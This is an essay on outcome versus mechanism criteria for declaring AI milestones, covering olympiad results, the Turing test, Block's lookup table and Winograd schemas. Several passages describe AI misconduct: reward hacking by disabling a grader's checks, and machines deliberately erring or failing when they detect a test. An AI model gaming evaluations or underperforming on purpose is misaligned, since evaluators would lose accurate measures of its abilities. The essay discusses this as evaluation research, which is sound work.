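# Should an AI milestone count if it was reached by an unintended route? Outcome and mechanism criteria compared

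## What does it mean to declare an AI milestone reached?

An AI milestone consists of a stated level of AI ability or effect, a test, and a rule for declaring that level reached. Milestones range from narrow ones, such as a gold-medal score at a mathematics contest, to broad claims, such as that a system can reason or can take over part of a researcher's job. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is an example of the latter. Test results for milestones shape what scientists and the public expect of AI. Yet Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score is not a direct measurement of ability. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability has already assumed something about what ability is.

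Whoever declares a milestone can judge the result alone or also consider how the system got it. The two approaches usually lead to the same verdict, except when a system reaches the right result in a way the test's designers had not planned for, such as by recalling memorized answers or tampering with the scoring program.

### The parts of a milestone

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, is a convenient example. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve a total of six hard problems, using pen and paper and without talking. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 35 points out of 42, the gold-medal threshold that year.

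The announcement had five parts, and people can dispute each of them separately. The first is the claim. The stated claim was only "gold-medal standard", but *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) also presents the contest as a test of "advanced mathematical problem-solving and reasoning capabilities", which is a much broader claim. OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the same olympiad, and its researcher Alexander Wei told Scientific American that the team wanted general-purpose methods, hoping they would carry over to fields outside mathematics. So the claim that interests people tends to be much broader than the second part, the test, which in this case consisted of six problems.

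The passing level for gold, such as a mark of 35, can also change from year to year because it depends only on how the human contestants did. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* calls medals a "fickle metric" for this reason. If one year's problems happen to suit machines but are hard for the teenage contestants, an AI gold that year means something different from an AI gold in another year.

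The conditions of the test matter at least as much. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but human experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which software can check a proof line by line, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 system read the official problem text and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Just after the 2025 contest, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity. He estimated that it varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance that people give the tool, and with how they report the results.

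The last question is who declares the milestone reached. In 2025 the IMO's coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they use for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. They confirmed only the answers, and according to a note at the foot of DeepMind's announcement, the review did not extend to the system, the processes or the underlying model. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying that the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing, whether humans had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results, so readers had to rely on the companies for that information.

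A year later the conditions were tighter. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a set time. Xiaohongshu added that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the organisers did the grading. In the same month an investor, Deedy Das, put the questions to four other models and reported on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42 out of 42. The two reports involve the same test, passing level and score, but they differ in the conditions and in who declared the result, so a careful reader would put more weight on the companies' result than on the LinkedIn post.

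### Outcome and mechanism criteria

Suppose three students each score 90% on an arithmetic exam. One worked the problems, one had seen the questions the night before, and one used a calculator.

Under an outcome criterion, a milestone is reached if a specified result occurs, however it came about. All three students pass by that rule. A mechanism criterion adds a condition on how the result came about. The condition can require something ("show your working") or forbid something ("no candidate may see the paper beforehand").

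Nearly everyone would fail the student who had seen the paper, because the examiner could learn almost nothing from that score about how the student would do on a different paper. The calculator is harder to judge. If the certificate is for mental arithmetic, the calculator did the work the exam was meant to test. But objecting to the calculator seems pedantic if the certificate is for bookkeeping, since every office has one. Whether a route is acceptable therefore depends on the claim that the result has to support. A route here means the way someone or something got to a result, including the data, tools, help and internal computation it used.

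Real rules usually combine outcome and mechanism criteria. An olympiad marker gives full credit for any correct proof, which is an outcome criterion. The marker doesn't need to check how the contestant found the proof because invigilators have already enforced a mechanism criterion by taking away phones, keeping contestants apart and watching the clock. When the same marker grades a proof from a company's data centre, the marking is just as strict, but no invigilators have enforced those conditions.

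### Three meanings of "mechanism"

People who insist that a result come about "in the right way" can have quite different things in mind.

People who question the route to a milestone may mean the conditions under which the system got the result: its data, tools, human help and time. DeepMind's 2025 system explored many solutions in parallel before answering. Its developers had also given it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included general tips on olympiad problems in its instructions. Riehl objects to a related practice, called best-of-n, in which a model writes several solutions and submits the strongest. This is like letting several students work separately and submitting only the best script. Human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed it.

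People who declare a milestone reached may instead be making a claim about the computation inside the system. *What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026) defines reasoning as a process of applying rules exactly, not as a kind of output. Under this definition, a system could reason validly and still miss its goal, or reach the goal by guessing or remembering, without reasoning. The paper's distinction comes partly from the economist Herbert Simon, who separated "procedural" rationality, the quality of the process by which someone decides, from "substantive" rationality, the quality of what they decide. If one accepts such a definition, the mechanism is part of the claim that a system reasons, and a correct answer is at most evidence for that claim.

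Or they may mean how developers built the system. DeepMind gave its contest model extra reinforcement learning (training in which rewards strengthen successful behaviour) on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Wei's emphasis on general-purpose methods also concerns how a system is built. A student who has spent a year studying only old olympiad papers may get the same medal as one with a broad mathematical education, but a university might still prefer to know which of them it is admitting.

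Most practical disputes over milestones are about the conditions under which the model reached them, such as whether it had seen the questions or had help. The more philosophical disputes, over whether a machine "really" reasons, are mostly about internal computation. It is easy to respond to one kind of dispute with evidence that bears only on the other. For example, showing that a language model had no internet access during the test will not persuade someone who doubts that its internal processing amounts to reasoning.

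### Basic terms

Memorization means recalling an answer, or a near copy of it, from training data instead of working it out. A model has memorized if it gives 391 for 17 × 23 because that line appeared in its training text, and then gets 17 × 24 wrong. The boundary is not always this clear. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, notes that researchers use several definitions, including the prominent one of word-for-word reproduction, and cites work suggesting that models may need to memorize some data before they can learn general patterns.

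Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a system's training data, or within its reach during the test. If the training data includes a website with last year's exam paper on it, the exam is contaminated, even if the model never uses the paper. Reworded copies also count. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports widespread rewordings of questions from benchmarks (standard sets of test items) in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers had made strong efforts to filter out duplicates.

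A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer on a test but not in the wider situation the test represents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a toy example in which a network has to sort pictures by the shape of an object, but the object's location also gives the answer away. A network can score perfectly by using location, then fail once the objects move. The classic animal example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reading people's expressions to know when to stop. As Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face.

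Cheating, which engineers often call reward hacking, means raising a score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), divides cheating into two kinds. A model can find the solution somewhere improper, such as an online walkthrough, or it can game the grader, for instance by disabling the checks that a piece of code has to pass. The post defines cheating by the damage to the measurement, so evaluators can apply the definition without deciding whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

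A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model that gets long multiplications wrong on its own may get them all right if the harness includes a calculator. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes any test of an "agent", a model that acts over many steps, as a test of the harness and the model together.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An arithmetic exam in very small print has poor construct validity because it partly measures eyesight. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychology, where testers needed a way to study things they could not verify directly, such as personality. One check is whether scores rise and fall with scores on tests of similar abilities, but not with scores on other tests. Memorization, shortcuts and cheating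 can all reduce a test's construct validity even when the scores look normal.

### Unintended and illegitimate routes

An unintended route is a way of passing a test that the test's designers did not mean to reward. Such a route can still be legitimate. On one very hard problem in the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof found a solution that Epoch AI describes as "very brute-force", where a human solver might have looked for an elegant idea. Epoch AI counts this as a sign that AI systems lack creativity, but does not suggest that the solution was wrong or that AlphaProof should have lost the points.

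Anthropic describes a case that went the other way. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 was taking a customer-service test in which it had to deal with a flight booking, and it discovered a loophole in the policy. By the letter of the test it failed, although Anthropic judged that it had come up with a better solution for the user. Since agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated, Anthropic advises test-builders that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. (The airline might see the matter differently. A loophole that delights the customer can still be one that the company wants closed, and a test of whether an agent upholds company policy would have been right to fail it.)

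Evaluators can record that a system did something unexpected before anyone decides whether to hold it against the score. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes AI reviewers that search the logs of test runs. Their scoring guide has categories for known kinds of cheating and a separate flag for an "unintended solution". Whether to hold such a solution against the score depends on whether the route broke a stated rule and whether the result still supports the claim.

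### What a declaration is for

The claim a result has to support depends on why someone is declaring the milestone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to settle their purpose first, because it shapes every later decision, from the choice of benchmark to the scoring.

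Declaring a milestone reached can be a scientific claim about what kind of ability a system has, a prediction that it will be useful for real work, or a warning that it is dangerous, for example because it can now break into computer networks. If the system recalled an answer instead of working it out, the result does not support a scientific claim about reasoning. The prediction may still hold for an employer whose tasks repeat, and the warning still holds if the attack works.

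The purpose can also change the passing level. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and makes three independent attempts. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A company that wants dependable customer service should use the chance that all three succeed, as Anthropic recommends for work where consistency is essential, while someone worried about an attacker who needs to get in only once should use the chance of at least one success. The network's guidance likewise suggests average accuracy for judging typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

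Results gathered for one purpose are sometimes misused as evidence for another. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a recurring failure in the assessment of AI systems already in use, and stresses that it can happen even when the data is accurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity, and that assessors must justify the evidence they require based on the particular claim, how severe an error would be and whether it could be reversed. The IMO's 2025 certificate is good evidence that a set of submitted proofs was correct, but an engineering firm that wants to know whether the same model can safely check its bridge calculations needs different evidence.

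## If the result is the same, why would the route matter?

The classic case for judging machines by results alone is the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" and set it aside within a paragraph. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He instead proposed a game in which a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

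Turing wanted the game to be open to machines that engineers had built largely by experiment and whose workings they could not satisfactorily describe. That description fits today's neural networks. But he limited the route in one way, to exclude human beings. Since a biologist might one day grow a person from a single cell, he ended up admitting only digital computers.

Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a March 2025 study took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged actual humans to be human.

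A test of behaviour can also reveal something about the route. Turing pointed out that oral exams already use a version of his game to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a candidate who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner can judge the candidate's understanding from the answers alone, because someone who had learnt by rote would not have answers ready for questions like these.

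Turing's imitation game rewards some mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. So a machine that passes has shown that it can seem human, and it may have had to hide some of its abilities to do so.

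### Capabilities, not processes

The best-known modern version of the outcome view comes from a group at Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023; presented at ICML 2024) sets out levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. A "Competent AGI", for instance, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The first of the paper's six principles for any definition of AGI is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes".

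"Levels of AGI" considers the imitation game a poor test because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. But the paper agrees with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks, and that it is much easier to measure and matters more for judging the machine's effects. Scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so the paper argues that a definition requiring consciousness would be impractical. It also argues against requiring a brain-like process, because transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have done so well without learning the way people do.

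In a footnote, "Levels of AGI" allows that progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, may one day make process measures possible, and that these could matter for future definitions of AGI. So part of the paper's objection to mechanism criteria is that nobody knew how to apply them in 2023. Better instruments would weaken that part of the objection, but not the argument about effects.

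The argument that only the result matters is strongest when the result is harmful. Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers and the staff can't open patient records. The harm to patients is the same whether the system copied its method from an old forum post or worked it out itself, so a rule that declared the system harmless because it had only remembered the attack would be a bad one.

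The route doesn't change the damage already done, but the hospital next door may still want to know it because it affects what anyone should expect next. Closing the hole that the system used ends the danger if the system can only repeat the one attack it remembers, but achieves very little if it can find new holes.

### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of outcome criteria also suspect that objections to the route are often excuses. Turing complained in 1950 that when people insist no machine will ever do some particular thing, showing them how a machine could do it makes little impression. They think the method, which must be mechanical, is "really rather base".

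The standard example is chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, over six games. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted telling students only a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. McDermott observed that, now that the prediction had failed, many people were "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent.

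By early 2026, language models had found correct proofs for some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that these proofs mostly came from searching and recombining existing techniques at speed. Turing had also responded to a version of this objection, asking who could be certain that their own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

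It is fair to accuse critics of moving the goalposts if they think of a condition on the route only after the machine has succeeded. The accusation is not fair if they have changed their minds because they learned something from the result. Deep Blue reached the milestone "A computer beats the world chess champion", regardless of how it chose its moves. But the match undermined many people's earlier assumption that anything able to play chess that well would be able to do a great deal else, and giving up that assumption is not moving the goalposts. We can tell these cases apart by asking critics, before the next attempt, which routes would count.

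### Block's lookup machine

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) describes the disagreement using two comparisons. Some people think intelligence is like a cold, which a child can fake by coughing because having a cold means having the germ as well as the symptoms. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, since anyone who can chat for an hour in perfect Italian is fluent.

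The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), tried to show that conversation can be faked. He imagined a team of programmers with unlimited time and money who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. They keep the ones in which the second party always replies sensibly and store them in a machine. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, and the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B, C.

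Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched the same idea in 1956, as Shieber notes, but Block built a full argument on it. If two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation while only one was intelligent, intelligence must depend partly on what happens inside them.

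Block's condition rules out at least one kind of process but does not require any particular one. He imagines meeting Martians who talk, trade and write for journals just as people do, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

He also gives an example that needs no unusual machine. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. In effect, the grandmasters are playing each other. Jones will either draw both games or win one and lose one, which would be a superb result for an amateur but is no evidence that Jones can play chess.

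Some philosophers dispute the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But most objections concern the machine's size.

### How large the table would be

Block estimated the number of possible hour-long conversations. He started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

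A smaller version of the machine stores a single reply for each situation, so only the interrogator's fifty sentences can vary. That cuts the total to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far too large to store. By the interrogator's sixth sentence, the machine needs (10¹⁵)⁶, or 10⁹⁰, stored replies, and physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block replied that the lookup table's size doesn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. Shieber grants him this. But someone who has just had a long conversation with an actual machine wants to know whether that machine could be a lookup table, and we can use physics to answer that.

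Shieber's calculation deliberately overestimates how much the table could store. If the whole accessible universe were divided into the smallest volumes that could each store one bit of information, it would hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Every extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover, so a table of that size can cover only conversations of up to log₂(10²⁰⁰) bits, or roughly 670. English carries about one bit per letter and five per word, so the table would run out after around 140 words, in less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe's capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude larger than estimated, the table would last for about 800 words, or under five minutes.

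Even that limit is too high, because a reply stored in a distant galaxy would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates that accounting for signal travel time lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a more realistic machine, with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

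So no machine that anyone could build would get through an open-ended conversation by pure lookup. This doesn't prove that a machine that does get through is intelligent. Shieber says only that Block's argument fails to show otherwise, and that some other argument might succeed. The calculation also doesn't exclude a hybrid that Block suggested, which combines a modest number of stored conversations with a set of tricks and does only as well as an ordinary, easily bored human.

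The calculation also depends on the interrogator being free to ask anything, which most AI tests don't allow. A benchmark with a thousand fixed questions needs a table with only a thousand rows, which would fit on a memory stick. If the questions were known in advance, a version of Block's machine that could pass the benchmark would be trivial to build, even though one that could hold an open conversation is physically impossible.

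### The 2026 dispute over general intelligence

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks revived these old arguments in *Nature*, where they argued that current language models already have general intelligence. When people judge one another's intelligence, they wrote in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". People go by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and the four think machines should be judged the same way. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence in their case: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems; and revolutionary discoveries. The four say that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans ever reach the third.

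The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered them in the comments at Daily Nous. He pointed out that a big enough lookup table could handle any typed task, so good output cannot be the definition of intelligence. He also disputed the claim of bias, arguing that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation and should consider everything we know. Shoppers can tell fruit at a glance. If they learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and it would be odd to accuse them of prejudice against the imitations.

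In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that language models are less mysterious than human minds because engineers built them and know how they work. Training optimises the models to predict the next word or word-fragment. Vannacci held that this already explains their behaviour without invoking understanding, and that establishing AGI would require evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

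This standard is too strict. Every computer program's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so no program could ever meet it, however capable. It also confuses knowing how a system was trained with knowing what the system learned to do. Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that developers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". Maudlin makes the better point that facts about a system's origin are evidence to weigh along with its behaviour, and can be outweighed.

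Another worry is that the participants were not all discussing the same milestone. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and his co-authors for slipping from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", and concludes that the bigger problem is the question they ask.

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) traces the problem to Turing's imitation game. He reads the game, which most writers treat as a practical shortcut, as a decision to count only behaviour as evidence of machine intelligence. Later researchers built their benchmarks on that decision, usually without noticing it. He compares this with psychology, where for about half a century after 1913 the behaviourists accepted only observable behaviour as scientific evidence, and could make little progress on memory or reasoning until they gave that up. He argues that AI research should likewise keep using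 behaviour as evidence but stop treating it as sufficient.

Konigsberg reads Turing a little harshly, saying that under his criterion a pass *answers* the question of whether a machine thinks. Turing called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he seems to have been replacing it rather than answering it. The criticism fits better with later people who kept the original question. When a company reports a test score and concludes that its model "reasons", it moves from what the system produced to a claim about how the system produced it.

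### What a pass says about the next case

Many people don't care whether a system is called "intelligent" and only want to know whether it will work on the next case. For them, the route matters to the extent that it changes their prediction, and simple arithmetic shows when it does.

Suppose a buyer is considering a model that has done well on a test. The buyer thinks it equally likely that the model uses a general method or a lookup method. The general method gets 90% of questions right whether or not it has met them before. The lookup method gets 90% of leaked questions right, because it has stored most of the answers, but only 20% of new ones. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact values.)

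Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, you multiply the odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the test questions had leaked, a right answer is equally likely by either route, so the buyer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1. The buyer learns nothing about the route from the pass, and would learn nothing from a thousand more leaked questions. The expected success rate on new cases is halfway between 90% and 20%, or 55%.

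Fresh questions do change the odds. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the general method by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each wrong answer divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the model gets eight out of ten right, the odds rise by a factor of 4.5⁸/8², or about 2,600.

| What the buyer sees | Odds, general to lookup | Expected success on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any results on leaked questions | 1 to 1 | 55% |
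| One fresh question, right | 4.5 to 1 | 77% |
| One fresh question, wrong | 1 to 8 | 28% |
| Ten fresh questions, five right | 1 to 18 | 24% |
| Ten fresh questions, eight right | 2,600 to 1 | 90% |

If the model answers eight out of ten good questions correctly, the buyer's forecast is practically the same as if an engineer had inspected the model's internals and certified that it used the general method. The questions probably also cost much less than the inspection.

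Real systems aren't limited to these two methods. A score of six out of ten would favour the general method by about two to one, but either method would produce that score only about one time in a hundred or less. A sensible buyer who saw it would suspect that the model was doing something else.

Shieber's 2007 paper gives an argument that doesn't require listing the possible methods. If k questions are drawn at random from the whole range that matters, a system that can handle fewer than half of that range has a probability of at most e^(−k/16) of answering at least three-quarters of them well. For 100 questions, that limit is about 1 in 500, and it shrinks quickly as k grows.

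The random draw is essential. If the questioner sticks to topics the system's makers have prepared, the transcript looks just as good but proves nothing about other topics. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and notes that someone who sees only the transcript can't tell it from a real one. The leaked test in the example has the same fault. Fresh outcome tests can therefore replace knowledge of the route when they resemble the cases someone cares about.

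### When the route adds information

Sometimes the test can't resemble those cases closely enough. A third method might have picked up the pattern of the test questions, so that it gets 90% of fresh questions right when they follow the pattern and 20% when they don't. Even the eight out of ten can't distinguish this method from the general one, because both get 90% of pattern-following questions right. A buyer who started at even odds between the two, and whose own work doesn't follow the pattern, is back to expecting 55% of answers to be right. Knowing how the system gets its answers would help a great deal here.

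Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed on the final rating but relied on different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models kept giving confident answers. A test using only well-documented sources would have missed this difference. The models' behaviour revealed it once somebody looked at the right cases, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer the finding as evidence against judging by behaviour. Knowing the route is often most useful because it suggests which cases to test.

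The route also matters when too few tests are possible. In the buyer's example, after one correct answer to a fresh question, there is still a chance of about 18% that the model is only looking things up. That may be acceptable for a tool that suggests film titles. But showing by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take millions of trials without a failure, and some tasks can't be tried in advance at all. In such cases, whoever decides whether to use the system will want to know why it should be expected to work.

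The last difficulty is that people can build a system specifically to pass a test they know about. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI system designed to track rats across a city. If that system passed a Turing test, the result would be astonishing and strong evidence of intelligence. But because nearly everyone has heard of the Turing test, the first machines to pass will be ones built to pass it, and their success will be much weaker evidence.

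The route matters because it affects how strongly a pass indicates general ability. If 90% of generally capable systems would pass a certain test, and only 1% of narrow ones would pass by luck, a pass multiplies the odds of general ability by 90. If developers then tune their narrow systems until 60% of them pass, a pass on the same test, at the same pass mark, multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An examiner who knew which systems had been tuned this way could discount their scores.

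A system can adapt to a test, just as its maker can. Turing's machine deliberately gets sums wrong because it is playing the imitation game, and Block points out that an intelligent machine might fail a test because it believed that acting intelligently was not in its interest. New questions won't fix this, because the machine can still tell that they are part of a test.

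## Does a reasoning test count as passed if the answers came from memory or surface cues?

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was meant to be harder to pass by trickery. By 2019, AI systems were answering about 90% of its questions correctly. Two people who had helped design the test then co-wrote a paper arguing that the systems had passed it without showing common sense, which it was meant to measure.

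### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of short puzzles about pronouns. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it's too big", and the test-taker must say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972. In his example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence". Readers know at once who "they" are in each version, apparently because they know what councillors and demonstrators tend to want.

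In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern pair each puzzle sentence with a version that has a key word changed. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the first noun, does no better than guessing. They also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. In a sentence about a racecar zooming by a school bus, for example, a program could guess which was "going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. To pass, a program would have to score about as well as people do, presumably close to 100%.

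In "The Winograd Schema Challenge", Levesque and colleagues claim that anything that answers a series of their questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full human sense. They then make a weaker claim, that it is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. They also waver on whether the route matters. They apply an outcome criterion when they say "so be it" if statistical methods work better than giving a program explicit knowledge. A little later they apply a mechanism criterion, saying that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing like reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. The paper gives no way to check the second criterion.

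Organisers ran the challenge as a contest only once, in 2016. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six entries scored 58%. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions, and by November another had reached 90.1%. People had scored 92% on about half of those questions.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who reported the 90.1% score, doubted that it meant much. *WinoGrande* gives the example of a puzzle in which a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees, so a program can answer from word associations alone. Earlier researchers had found such associations in 37 of the 273 questions. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236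 would score only about 57%, so cues this obvious can't explain a score of 90%.

Sakaguchi and colleagues built a filter to remove puzzles that could be solved from subtler cues. They paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of new puzzles and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on those numbers and discarded any puzzle that the classifiers usually answered correctly. On the 12,282 puzzles that remained, the best model scored 79.1%, against 94% for people.

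One discarded pair concerned a monkey who loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A program can solve it by matching pleasant words with pleasant words. This isn't obviously disqualifying, since knowing that we love what excites us is a small piece of common sense, but the program can make the match without any idea of what a monkey or a ball is.

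Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an experiment that gave more direct evidence of a model using surface cues. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model that had scored above 80% on the challenge in some cases, on nonsensical versions of the sentences. People wouldn't be expected to answer these correctly, and guessing would give 50%, but RoBERTa still got at least 60% right.

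Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had been easy to grade but was not an adequate test of common sense. They blamed their own assumption that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, machines would have to do so too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the puzzles without any understanding.

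### The verdict in hindsight

This verdict is right about the 2019 result. The record-setting model had been trained on about 40,000 similar sentences, and its score showed little except that it could choose between two nouns.

The case against general-purpose models was weaker even then. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's criticisms did not cover systems like GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and scored 88.3% without special training for the task. A pass by a system that nobody tuned for the test is better evidence of general ability, but its training text may have included the questions. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts showing that 58% of the Winograd puzzles appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and about 30% in another, the Pile.

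The paper's view of what machines could do has aged less well. In 2022, as the paper noted, language models still often gave nonsensical answers to simple questions. It suggested that a better test might ask a system to read a long document and answer free-form questions about it, or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Models in 2026 routinely do both. They make mistakes, but we would not normally say that a person who did both as well lacked common sense.

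Kocijan and colleagues had also warned that learning enough patterns to solve the trophy puzzle was "not even guaranteed to be progress" on the larger problem. It turned out to be progress, since the systems that now do the broader tasks are larger, later language models of the same kind. The 2019 pass was therefore a good sign for the approach, even though it was poor evidence about the abilities of the model that passed.

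### A shortcut in medical imaging

Shortcuts do more harm when doctors rely on the answers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Each network's score was how often it ranked an X-ray from a COVID-19 patient above one from a patient without the disease, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The networks scored about 0.99 on new images from the same sources as the training images, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

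The positive and negative training images came largely from different places, so anything that identified the place also predicted the diagnosis. The networks used details such as the position of the patient's shoulders and the lettering that radiographers add at the edge of an image.

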